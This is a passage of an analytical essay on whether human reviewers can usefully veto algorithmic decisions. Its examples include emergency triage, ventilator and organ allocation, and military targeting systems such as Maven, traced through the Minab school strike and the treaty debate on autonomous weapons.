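A nurse's judgement may add less on average than one would expect, given that the nurse can see the patient. In a 2025 study by Nover and colleagues, which the medical reference service epocrates summarises, nurses at several emergency departments predicted during triage whether each patient would be admitted. They were right 81.6 per cent of the time, compared with 85.4 per cent for a machine-learning model. The nurses identified 64.8 per cent of the patients whom doctors admitted, and the model identified 70.8 per cent. These figures imply that doctors admitted about one patient in five and that the model also produced fewer false alarms. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model did not improve it.

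This result weakens the argument that nurses should have a veto because they see what the software can't. If their observations added much information about admission, the combination should have predicted it better than the model alone. But a nurse might add nothing to the prediction for most patients and still catch a rare, dangerous mistake, which would barely change an average over thousands of visits. Admission also differs from urgency, since a patient with a severe allergic reaction needs treatment within minutes but may go home the same day.

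Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) reports that a software alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, prompted staff at a Nevada emergency department to prepare intravenous fluids for a patient on dialysis. Patients whose kidneys don't work can't easily get rid of extra fluid, and a clinician intervened before the patient received any. Averages can hide mistakes like this, but one case doesn't show how often staff stop a bad alert or wrongly dismiss a good one.

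### Overrides on a telephone triage line

*A Prospective, Observational Study Evaluating the Impact and Safety* (Fogelson, Russi and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest count of overrides. The study followed callers to a nurse telephone line run by a health system in Minnesota and Wisconsin. The nurses use a decision-support program that recommends anything from home care to calling 911. From October 2020, nurses could call an emergency physician for a second opinion, and the service encouraged them to do so when the program recommended immediate care.

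The physicians agreed with the program in 56 per cent of 15,196 consultations. They chose something less urgent in 34 per cent and something more urgent in 10 per cent. Such programs are designed to err on the side of caution, so it makes sense that most of the changes lowered the urgency. This bias also makes the physicians' job easier, because if they know about it, they know which recommendations to doubt.

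The 44 per cent covers only the calls that nurses referred, so it is not an override rate for the whole program. The line now takes more than 400,000 calls a year, so the nurses referred only a small fraction of calls over nearly four years, presumably the ones they were unsure about.

The physicians recommended less urgent care than the program did for 5,164 patients, 32 per cent of whom still went to an emergency department within 72 hours. The published counts suggest that hospitals admitted, observed or transferred about 131 of them, or 2.5 per cent of all the patients downgraded. The figure was about 7 per cent both for patients whom the physicians upgraded and for those where they agreed with the program. The physicians therefore seem to have picked out lower-risk patients to downgrade. But people told they needn't go to hospital are less likely to go, which lowers the figure whatever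 their condition. Among patients who did go, the shares were much closer, at roughly 8 per cent for the downgraded, 9 per cent for the upgraded and 10 per cent for the rest.

Fogelson and colleagues show a veto in regular use. The physicians had a reason to expect errors and no software target to meet, and the nurses passed them few enough calls that they could think about each one. The researchers didn't count deaths, missed diagnoses or admissions to intensive care, and they warn against inferring cause from their results.

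### Ventilators and the separate triage officer

A nurse who puts one patient at triage level 2 makes the others wait a little longer, but a doctor who gives one patient the last ventilator may be letting another die. In 2020 many US hospitals adopted or adapted protocols for deciding who gets a ventilator when there are too few, and a model policy from the University of Pittsburgh was among the most influential.

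The protocols typically began with a score, and many used the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which rates the failure of each of six organ systems from 0 to 4, for a total of up to 24. The Pittsburgh policy converted the SOFA total into one to four points and added more for patients whose other illnesses made them unlikely to live long. Patients with the fewest points got priority.

The policy then gave the decision to a triage officer, an experienced clinician who was not treating any of the patients concerned. The treating doctor supplied the facts and could appeal, but couldn't overrule the officer. The policy separated the roles to promote objectivity, avoid conflicts of commitment, and spare doctors the distress of denying care to their own patients.

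Suppose ten patients, each with a different doctor, need ventilators and only three are available. Seven patients rank too low to get one, and each of their doctors can truthfully say that the score leaves out something important about that patient. If all seven doctors can veto the ranking, the ventilators will go to the patients whose doctors were most stubborn or acted first. A dispatcher with one ambulance and two patients weighs the needs of both, but a treating doctor has a duty to only one of the patients who need a ventilator.

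Taking the veto away risks losing useful knowledge, because the treating doctor is also the person most likely to know that the score is wrong. The Pittsburgh policy tried to keep some of that knowledge through appeals. A doctor or family could appeal a first decision only on the ground that the triage team had miscalculated the score or misapplied a tiebreaker, but the policy allowed broader appeals if the team proposed to take a ventilator away from a patient already using it. Both kinds of appeal had to be quick.

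An appeal that can only correct errors in calculating a score, such as a wrong laboratory result, doesn't help when the score itself predicts badly. SOFA predicted badly for patients with Covid-19 pneumonia. In 2021 Robert Raschke and colleagues examined the scores of 675 such patients from just before doctors put them on ventilators. When a patient who died was compared with one who survived, the one who died had the worse score only 59 per cent of the time. Chance would give 50 per cent, and ranking by age alone gave 66 per cent. A hospital that strictly followed its protocol would have turned many patients away using a score not much better than chance, and nearly all of those decisions would have stood under the permitted appeal.

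This is a stronger argument for testing the score than for giving every doctor a veto, since vetoes from seven doctors, each favoring their own patient, would not have made the ranking more accurate. The officer is a better candidate for a veto because someone with no patient of their own could depart from the score for a stated reason without the conflict of interest that disqualified the treating doctors.

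### The Dutch experiment

The Netherlands also prepared for "code black", the point at which hospitals would have to choose between patients on non-medical grounds. The country never reached that point, but Van den Bosch and colleagues used the scenario to test how much of this decision people could hand over to software. They ran the experiment in February 2021, during public debate about the plans.

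Twenty-one volunteers, none with a medical background, each played a physician on duty. In every round they sent each of 16 fictitious patients to one of three intensive-care beds, one of six ward beds, or home. They worked first alone, then with a software agent in three different ways, in random order.

| Arrangement | Who decided | Keeping to guidelines, compared with working alone | Moral load, compared with working alone |
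|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The participant, after seeing the agent's data and advice | Better | No significant difference |
| Shared patients | The participant and the agent, each for some patients | Better, and the best of all | No significant difference |
| Prior instructions | The agent, for every patient | No significant difference | Lower |

"Moral load" is the participants' own rating, given afterwards, of how heavily the choices weighed on them. To measure adherence to guidelines, the researchers asked an ambulance nurse with over 20 years' experience which decisions would be acceptable for each patient. On average, only 54 per cent of decisions were acceptable. More simulated patients also survived when the agent gave advice or handled some of the patients than when it made every decision.

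According to the paper's summary, participants could exercise more control when the agent advised them or shared the work. The evidence is their better adherence to guidelines and greater engagement. But participants' own ratings of their control did not differ significantly between arrangements, nor did their contentment with the decisions.

The agent gave each patient 1, 2 or 3 points for mild, moderate or severe symptoms, then added the average of five values between −1 and +1, for fitness, age, profession, gender and marital status. Some of these values reflected the participant's own stated views. A total of 3 or more meant intensive care, and 2 or more meant a ward bed, if one was free.

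Because the symptom points and the cut-offs are both whole numbers, a patient with severe symptoms got intensive care if the average of the other five values was zero or above, and went to the ward if it was even slightly below. In one of the paper's examples, the participant favoured older people, women, married people and care workers. An unmarried 28-year-old male librarian with moderate symptoms and low fitness scored 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, and the agent would send him home. With severe symptoms he would score 2.2 and still miss intensive care. Most people who said in a questionnaire that marriage should count for something probably didn't intend it to have this much effect.

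The weak result for prior instructions may therefore be due more to this formula than to instructing software in advance. A better formula might have kept to the guidelines more closely than the participants did. Everybody also worked alone first, so some of the improvement with advice or sharing may have come from practice, which couldn't help where the agent made all the decisions.

When participants shared the work with the agent, it warned them if the bed it had selected was taken, and handed back patients whose scores were close together. Participants could therefore focus on the cases where the formula was least decisive. That might explain why decisions followed the guidelines most closely when the work was shared, though the experiment didn't test this separately.

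Van den Bosch and colleagues found no connection between the decisions and the participants' moral values, and suggest that the questions they asked were too shallow to reveal what people really believed. That can't be the whole explanation, because the agent acting on prior instructions used those same answers and its decisions didn't match them either. The measure looks faulty. If a participant favoured married people, it counted sending a married patient home as a breach of the participant's values, apparently even if the patient was only mildly ill.

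The lower moral load could be good or bad. One purpose of the triage officer was to relieve doctors of an unbearable choice. But participants liked the task least when the agent did everything, and several told the experimenter that they felt less involved. The paper cites an earlier study in which medical experts tended to distance themselves from an agent's decisions even after being told to stay critical. A reviewer who feels that the decisions are someone else's is unlikely to veto many of them.

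These results don't transfer directly to a hospital. The sample was small, no real patient depended on the outcome, and trained doctors might have controlled the agent better. The single expert also judged each patient without knowing how many beds were free. A participant could therefore lose a mark while following the purpose of the guidelines, for example by sending a severely ill but otherwise fit patient to the ward to save the last intensive-care bed for someone in worse condition.

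### Organs allocated out of sequence

Organs are always scarce, so transplant programmes always rank patients to allocate them. In the United States, a national computer system compares each organ from a deceased donor with the people waiting and produces a ranked list called the match run. For a kidney, the order depends on factors such as blood type, immune compatibility, time on the waiting list and distance from the donor. A regional non-profit organ procurement organisation then offers the organ to the patients' hospitals in that order.

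A surgeon may refuse an offer on a patient's behalf, for instance because the donor was too old. The offer then goes to the next person on the list. Allocation out of sequence is a different kind of override. The procurement organisation passes over patients on the list without making them a real offer, and gives the organ to a hospital further down that it expects to accept it.

Organs deteriorate while they wait to be accepted. If a kidney from an elderly donor gets 20 refusals in a row and each takes half an hour, ten hours pass, and the next surgeon has a better reason to refuse than the first one did. More than a quarter of the kidneys that US surgeons recover for transplant go unused. Federal rules let a transplant programme give an organ to any medically suitable candidate if the organ would otherwise be wasted.

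Skipping patients on the transplant waiting list, an exception meant for emergencies, has become common practice. The New York Times reported in February 2025 that procurement organisations had skipped patients in nearly 20 per cent of transplants from deceased donors in 2024, about six times as often as a few years earlier. There were about 41,000 such transplants that year, so this would be around 8,000 cases.

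The objection is that the list represents a public agreement about who should come first, and the people an organisation skips have often waited for years. They may never learn they were skipped and so be unable to contest it. The organisation also chooses which hospital to call, which favours hospitals that have good relations with it or accept organs quickly, and their patients.

Records of completed transplants can't show how many organs are saved by skipping the list, because nobody knows what would have happened if the offers had continued. Suppose the list was skipped for 100 organs. If 30 of them would otherwise have gone to waste, skipping produced 30 extra transplants and moved the other 70 organs from higher-ranked patients to lower-ranked ones. The practice is easy to defend if the number is 80, but mostly amounts to queue-jumping if it is 5. The proportion of kidneys that went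 unused rose over the same years, which counts against the claim that skipping the list saves organs. However, it may have risen for other reasons, such as older donors, and might have risen further without the skipping.

Incentives help to explain why procurement organisations used their veto more than the Polish clerks used theirs. A clerk who changed a profile had to justify it and gained nothing. A procurement organisation that skips the list places an organ sooner, and under a 2020 rule change the federal government grades these organisations partly on how many of their organs surgeons transplant. The lowest-graded can lose their certification. The organisation has the time, information and authority to override the list, but it also has a stake in the result, which was the reason stated in the ventilator protocols for taking the decision away from treating doctors.

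By 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration, the federal agency that oversees the transplant network, had directed the network to bring skipping under control. A ban on skipping would protect the order of the list but waste some of the kidneys that the exception is meant to save. A rule that let an organisation leave the list only after a set number of refusals would waste fewer kidneys, and an auditor could check compliance.

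## Military targeting: volume, old data and the final human decision

Unlike refusing a dispatch, refusing a strike can be the cautious choice, especially in planned targeting, where a building will usually still be there the next day. But an officer needs some reason to doubt the target. In the best-documented recent case, the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, the people who could have stopped the attack seem to have had no such reason.

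### Recommending a target and attacking it

The systems in this section, Israel's Lavender and Gospel and the US military's Maven, recommend targets to people, who then decide whether to strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that an autonomous weapon, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets itself using its sensors and a stored description of what to look for, so its user may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. A drone is not autonomous in this sense if a remote operator selects the targets and decides whether to attack them.

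A recommending system therefore keeps a person in the loop, while an autonomous weapon has a person on the loop at most. The difference shrinks if the person approves every recommendation. It still matters legally, because the treaty talks concern weapons that select and attack targets themselves, not missiles that fly to coordinates an officer has approved.

Two accounts of US practice, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, and the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which appears to be an investigation by Bloomberg, describe the path of a target that planners choose in advance. Put together, they give roughly this sequence:

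| Stage | Human check |
|---|---|
| Analysts classify a site and enter it in an intelligence database | Analysts update the entry when the site changes |
| US Central Command (Centcom), which runs operations in the Middle East, keeps a target list | Targeting staff and military lawyers examine the entries |
| Maven combines the data and recommends which sites to strike first | Planners accept, drop or reorder the recommendations |
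| Civilian-harm specialists may map who lives and works nearby | The specialists warn of risks (routine in recent years, but not mandatory) |
| The strike is 24 to 48 hours away | Reviewers confirm that the target is still legitimate, and can ask for a computer comparison of old and new images |
| The plan goes to a commander | The commander approves or rejects the strike, with legal advice |
| A crew prepares the missile | The crew can query an order, but works from coordinates |

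The later reviewers mostly see what the analysts entered at the first of the seven checks. Unless one of them looks at something else, a mistake made there can pass through the other six.

### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Reports from Gaza made review times a public issue. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender scores people on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that intelligence staff used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the Gospel produced 100 a day during the 2021 fighting.

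Citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine in April 2024 that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. The officers said the military had checked a sample of several hundred names, found the system about 90 per cent accurate, and then allowed staff to treat its output almost as an order. One officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each suspected junior member before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man, and that he had "zero added value as a human".

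If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 names were wrong. According to the report, these included police officers, civil defence workers and militants' relatives whose communications resembled a militant's. Checking the target's sex would catch almost none of these errors, only cases such as a woman now using a suspect's phone. If such cases made up one error in ten, a reviewer who did every check correctly would still miss 90% of the errors.

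The 20-second reviews fit better with an instruction to trust the list than with a shortage of time. The officer said he handled dozens of targets a day, and 90 reviews of 20 seconds take half an hour, though he may have had other work.

The Israeli military denied the account. It said it doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. In June 2024 it repeated that such systems only assist analysts. Later reporting did not settle the dispute. In December 2024 the Washington Post reported that senior officers had argued since before the war about whether AI recommendations got enough scrutiny.

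The two sides may be describing different things, since a directive can require an independent examination that officers under pressure don't carry out. Abraham's sources were few and anonymous, and they spoke about one class of targets in the first weeks of the war. Their account is evidence that very short reviews happened, but it doesn't show how common they were across the war. The military could settle much of the disagreement by publishing how long its analysts spent on each recommendation and how many they rejected.

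### Maven and a thousand targets in a day

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. The software company Palantir makes the current version, the Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 kinds of data. The system runs Anthropic's AI model Claude, but accounts conflict on what Claude does. Military Times writes that Claude ranks targets by importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike, while Albergotti says it scans and summarises documents. If Military Times is right, a lawyer reviewing a strike may start from a draft by the same system that recommended it, and would then be anchored to its conclusion.

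US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. By the war's 32nd day, the Trump administration put the total at 11,000, or about 340 a day, according to Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. In a recording played on the programme, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, claimed that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq had taken 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person had done the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks.

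Taken literally, Sankar's numbers mean that the new plan took at least 1,300 times less work per target. The older plan took at least 1,300 person-weeks for 1,000 targets, and the new one took two person-weeks for 2,000. One person working 12 hours a day for two weeks would have had five minutes per target. Sankar was promoting his company's product and may have been counting only the task that the software speeds up. He was also talking about planning, and his figure doesn't measure how long anyone spent checking the result.

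The Los Angeles Times gives a more modest account, reporting that staff used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets and that Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. That time is for a whole list, not for one target. No official has said how long reviewers spent on each target in Iran.

The staff needed for a careful review is easier to estimate, using the same hours-per-case arithmetic as for dispatchers. Spending one hour on each of 1,000 targets takes 1,000 hours, which is a single day's work for about 42 people working round the clock or 125 people on eight-hour shifts. But the military can review fixed targets before the day of the strike. Over five days, it would need 25 people working eight hours a day, or 125 if five different specialists each spent an hour on every target. These are small numbers for a campaign of this size, so a shortage of people can't by itself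 explain a cursory review.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the staff of the Pentagon's civilian-harm units by roughly 90 per cent, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one. That person would need 25 working weeks to spend an hour on each of the first day's targets, compared with two and a half weeks for the team of ten.

More strikes lead to more mistakes, even if reviews are no worse than before. If one in 1,000 approved targets is really a civilian site, a campaign of 50 strikes would probably not hit any such site, but a campaign of 11,000 would hit 11 on average.

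### The school in Minab

Two Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school and its grounds on the first morning of the war. Published death tolls differ. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports the tolls given by a United Nations fact-finding mission and by the local prosecutor. Military Times and *Bloomberg*, a piece on the Azerbaijani site Minval Politika, give higher figures.

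| Source of the count | Deaths | Details |
|---|---|---|
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 children |
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers; the published categories add up to 155 |
| UN and Iranian officials, in Military Times | At least 168 | More than 100 under the age of 12 |
| Iranian authorities, in Minval Politika | 175 | 168 schoolgirls; 95 people injured |

The number 168 appears once as the total and once as the number of schoolgirls, so somebody probably confused the two. The mission's and the prosecutor's counts are almost the same and seem the most reliable.

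The building stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside its perimeter. According to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited by Military Times, the wall between them was built some time between 2013 and 2016. An image from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. In 2019 a US intelligence analyst recorded changes at the site in a system not connected to the main intelligence database, which continued to list the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

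NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* relays a June 2026 New York Times report that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite images that didn't show the school. Images of that age would date from about 2019, when signs of a school were already visible from space. Either the images were older than reported or nobody recognised the school in them.

Whether people or software made the mistake has been disputed since March. Less than three weeks after the strike, Albergotti reported that former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed the humans who compile target lists. His article argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because software can compare thousands of images and even an internet search would have found the school. Six months later, officials involved in the Pentagon's own inquiry told Bloomberg that staff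 had entered the site into Maven with its wrong classification and that it was among the targets recommended for the first day. Some Centcom personnel relied too much on the software and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence.

The later report corrects the earlier one on Maven's role but doesn't contradict it about the list. People made the record and failed to update it, Maven turned it into a recommendation, and other people took the lack of a warning as a sign that the record was sound. That last step is an error of omission, like those found in flight-simulator experiments on automation bias. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that no evidence shows its software was to blame. If so, the staff and the supplier each thought that checking the data was the other's job, and nobody met both parts of the tracing condition.

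The UN mission reported in September 2026 that it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It found no evidence of military use of the school. According to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), the mission also rejected the possibility that missiles meant for the base had hit the school by accident. The building itself was the target, but this doesn't mean that anyone knew it was a school. The Business Times' *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* quotes the mission as saying that the United States was aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted "recklessly", which the mission considers worse than negligence.

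The mission is an investigative body, not a court, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than the one for a criminal conviction. The Pentagon declined to comment on the report, and the White House said the UN Human Rights Council, which the mission reports to, had achieved nothing for human rights. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, although Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress in May that the inquiry "correlated" the strike with a US attack.

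The Pentagon's inquiry began in March. One of Bloomberg's sources said in June that investigators had handed over their material in April and that Centcom was still reviewing it, according to Mail.ru's *СМИ назвали ошибки США, приведшие к атаке на школу в Иране*. The inquiry's findings were still unpublished on 23 October, when the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision (EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026)). Nobody has produced evidence that he is wrong. But the main points about Maven's role still come from anonymous officials, and human approval of the strike wouldn't show whether the person who gave it could have known the building was a school.

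### Which check could have caught the error

Adding reviewers helps little if they all consult only the same record. If five people each have a 40 per cent chance of noticing that a site is civilian, and they work from separate evidence, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 per cent. If all five read only the same outdated entry, the chance is close to zero. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that confidence in the military classification stayed high at every stage, as would be expected if each reviewer treated the previous approval as evidence that the record was correct.

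The best opportunity came in 2019, seven years before the strike, when the analyst did the difficult part by noticing the change. A link between that system and the main database, or a rule requiring somebody to act on such notes, might have removed the school from the list before Maven or any commander saw it.

The review in the last 24 to 48 hours could also have worked if the reviewers had looked at a recent image. Albergotti's sources say that reviewers who noticed an anomaly would normally have asked for a computer comparison of old and new images. But a reviewer with only an old image has no anomaly to notice. Comparing images for every target would have removed this obstacle, as would searching public sources. The school had its own website, and Reuters found it in a scan of Iranian business listings.

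The civilian-harm team might also have caught the error, because its job included mapping civilian life around a target. No one on the team reviewed the site, partly because of the cuts and partly because planners had decided not to involve the team. The officials who described the inquiry couldn't say whether a review would have raised questions. It would have had a better chance than another reading of the database, because the team starts with a target's surroundings instead of its file.

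Lawyers and commanders come later in the process and rely more on information from others. Without knowing anything about Minab, a lawyer can ask how old the newest image is, and a commander can refuse any target whose newest image is more than, say, six months old. The launch crew had almost no chance of catching the error.

An extra hour per target would therefore have helped only if the reviewer had used it to seek fresh evidence. In this case, a veto would have hindered the campaign little. If an officer had postponed the strike for a day to get a new photograph, US forces would still have hit more than 99.9 per cent of the first day's targets. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, so some delays would have mattered, but it is hard to see how this one could have.

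Since the strike, Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a secondary account of further Bloomberg reporting. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, but it still can't correct the official database. Planners also use more public information. The changes address the right fault, but they may also strengthen a habit that contributed to it, which was relying on Maven to catch stale data. Staff now have better grounds for relying on it, and may check even less when no flag appears.

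### Whether Maven increased civilian deaths in Somalia

One strike can't show whether software makes targeting more or less accurate overall. Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, tried to examine this with data from Somalia, where US forces introduced Maven's image recognition in December 2017. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, compared the two years before its introduction with the two years after. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which takes them from a version of Shabibi's article on the news site The Intercept. Only the deaths per strike are calculated from those figures.

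| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths comes from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose by about six percentage points, but the margin of error is about 11 points either way, even if we treat the strikes as independent, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

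The study doesn't show that Maven caused any of this. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened the rules for strikes there. That change alone could explain why there were more strikes and more deaths per strike. No one outside the military knows which of the 153 strikes used Maven. The article says that other factors contributed, and that it is nearly impossible to establish AI's role across enough cases while the Pentagon rarely discloses where it used AI.

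The headline of the Intercept version (Shabibi, 2026), *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is literally true but suggests that AI caused the increase. The article's narrower claim is that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, as its advocates say it did. The data support that claim, but they are also compatible with Maven having prevented some deaths while looser rules caused more. A fair test would compare strikes with and without the software under the same rules, and only the military has the records needed to do this.

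Maven's part is known in one case, at least from a journalist's account. During the 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, the software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The strike killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released a second review. The software correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander had to judge whether its passengers were a threat.

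That distinction also limits what accuracy figures can show. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Military Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad conditions, Maven's rate was below 30 per cent. Those figures are now old, but even perfect object recognition would only have identified a building at Minab, not what it was used for.

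### The Pentagon's rule and its dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's main rule on human control is Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 text requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each attack. The US government has argued that "appropriate" has to vary with the weapon and the situation, and that a person can exercise judgement by deciding where, when and against what to use a weapon, without controlling it manually afterwards.

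The flexibility has a practical basis. A ship under missile attack may have only seconds to respond, and requiring an operator to approve each shot could get the crew killed. But unlike Article 36's original demand for human action to start each attack, such a broad phrase sets no specific requirement that an officer could cite when refusing an order.

The directive governs weapons, and a system like Maven, which recommends targets, isn't a weapon. A Tomahawk flying to coordinates that a commander has approved seems to satisfy the directive completely. The Pentagon could therefore fully follow its rule on autonomous weapons at Minab, because the failure was in what the humans knew. Cooper has said that humans kept the final authority over what to strike and when, and the reporting gives no reason to doubt him.

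The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 also concerned full autonomy. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which it said current models were too unreliable to control. When the company kept refusing in February, Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk, a label that threatens a company's business with military contractors. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

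The Pentagon argued that elected governments and the law should set the limits on military force, and that a supplier shouldn't be able to veto a lawful operation. Anthropic argued that a company may decline to sell a product for a use in which it expects the product to fail. Both positions are reasonable, but neither would have protected the school. Anthropic's limits allowed Claude to help rank targets as long as people made the decisions, and a supplier can't review target files it doesn't see.

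### Treaty talks and the Geneva mandate

Many governments want binding international rules. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). The usual proposal, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) supports, would ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users can't predict, and restrict all others so that humans keep control.

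One objection is that the law of war already applies. It requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions, whatever weapon they use. The ICRC replies that an attacker can't reliably meet these obligations with a weapon whose effects are hard to predict or limit. The Minab strike partly supports both positions. It doesn't reveal a missing rule, because attackers already had a duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. But that duty didn't prevent the strike, and months later nobody has publicly answered for it.

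A ban would also be hard to verify, because the same drone may wait for an operator's approval or attack without it, depending on a software setting that inspectors can't see from outside. A state that kept to the ban might then face an enemy that broke it. Supporters can answer that treaties have changed what armies buy and train for even where inspection was weak, though that argument is less persuasive if the leading producers don't join.

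A ban also faces the humanitarian argument that autonomous weapons might one day make fewer mistakes than people. The Somali data can't confirm this, and builders of such weapons are not yet relying on it. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times leaves the final decision to strike to an operator. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs one of them, says automatic targeting finds less than half the targets because the rest are camouflaged. He still wants to reduce the human role over time, so a ban that barely restricts such companies today could restrict them more later.

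The states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that covers mines and blinding lasers, have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. They decide by consensus, so one country can block any decision. Their review conference in Geneva in November 2026 was supposed to move from discussion to negotiation. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed this, and 163 states had called for it at the UN the month before.

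The conference ended early on 21 November without committing to a binding agreement. The United States and Russia opposed one, and some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The states agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument, according to the Associated Press report *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, published by WFTV. A group of government experts has two years to write it and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

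The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The experts now have a text to write and a deadline, which is more than the talks had produced in the previous decade. But they are discussing weapons that select and attack targets themselves. Unless they widen that scope, the rules that applied at Minab would still cover a system like Maven and the officers who review its recommendations, even with a strong and binding text in 2028.

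## Designs that keep a veto usable or move control elsewhere

Dispatch services, hospitals and armies can change how their reviewers work without waiting for a treaty. Some changes protect the veto over each case by giving the reviewer more time, information, independence or authority. Where a person can't usefully check every case, other changes move the human decision to before or after the system handles the cases.

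### Judging the case before seeing the recommendation

To protect independent judgement, a hospital can hide the software's proposed urgency level until the nurse has examined the patient and entered their own. If the two levels match, the patient joins the queue. Otherwise, the nurse reassesses the patient or a second nurse decides.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, had 150 people in Spain judge three criminal cases from witness statements. A supposed AI gave advice, which was wrong in the third case. In that case, 66.2 per cent of those who judged before seeing the advice were right, compared with 36.8 per cent of those who saw it first. Once the people who judged first had seen the advice and could confirm or change their answer, only 43.2 per cent of them were right. The comparable figure for those who saw the advice first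 was 34.2 per cent, and the difference could be due to chance.

Few people adopted the AI's verdict outright. Of the 74 who judged first, 32 ended with the right answer, 10 with the AI's and, by subtraction, 32 with a "medium" probability of guilt. A dispatcher with one ambulance can't choose a middle option like that. So recording a first judgement seems worthwhile mainly if the service acts on it, for example by sending each disagreement to a colleague who doesn't know which answer came from the software.

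Judging before seeing the software's advice can also reduce accuracy when the software is good. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US physicians written cases to diagnose. The physicians scored 75 per cent with ordinary reference sources, 82 per cent when they answered first and then saw an AI's analysis, and 85 per cent when they saw the AI's analysis first. The difference between the two AI scores was not significant, but on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians scored 8.9 points higher when they saw the AI's analysis first. Answering first also took about a minute longer per case, although that difference could be due to chance too.

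Another problem in the trial was that the software had access to the doctor's answer. When doctors went first, the AI's supposedly independent list repeated all three of their initial diagnoses in 48 per cent of a sample of cases, compared with 3 per cent when the AI went first. A hospital that wants two separate opinions has to withhold the doctor's answer from the software, and the software's answer from the doctor, until both have been recorded.

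Committing to an answer first may also make people less willing to change it. In a small follow-up analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch to the AI's, even after allowing for which of the two was right. However, *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that five physicians who diagnosed first later converged strongly on the AI's view, and did so more than six who worked alongside it. Having staff answer first makes the most sense where they too often follow wrong advice, and the least where they already reject too much good advice.

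### Caseload limits and separate evidence

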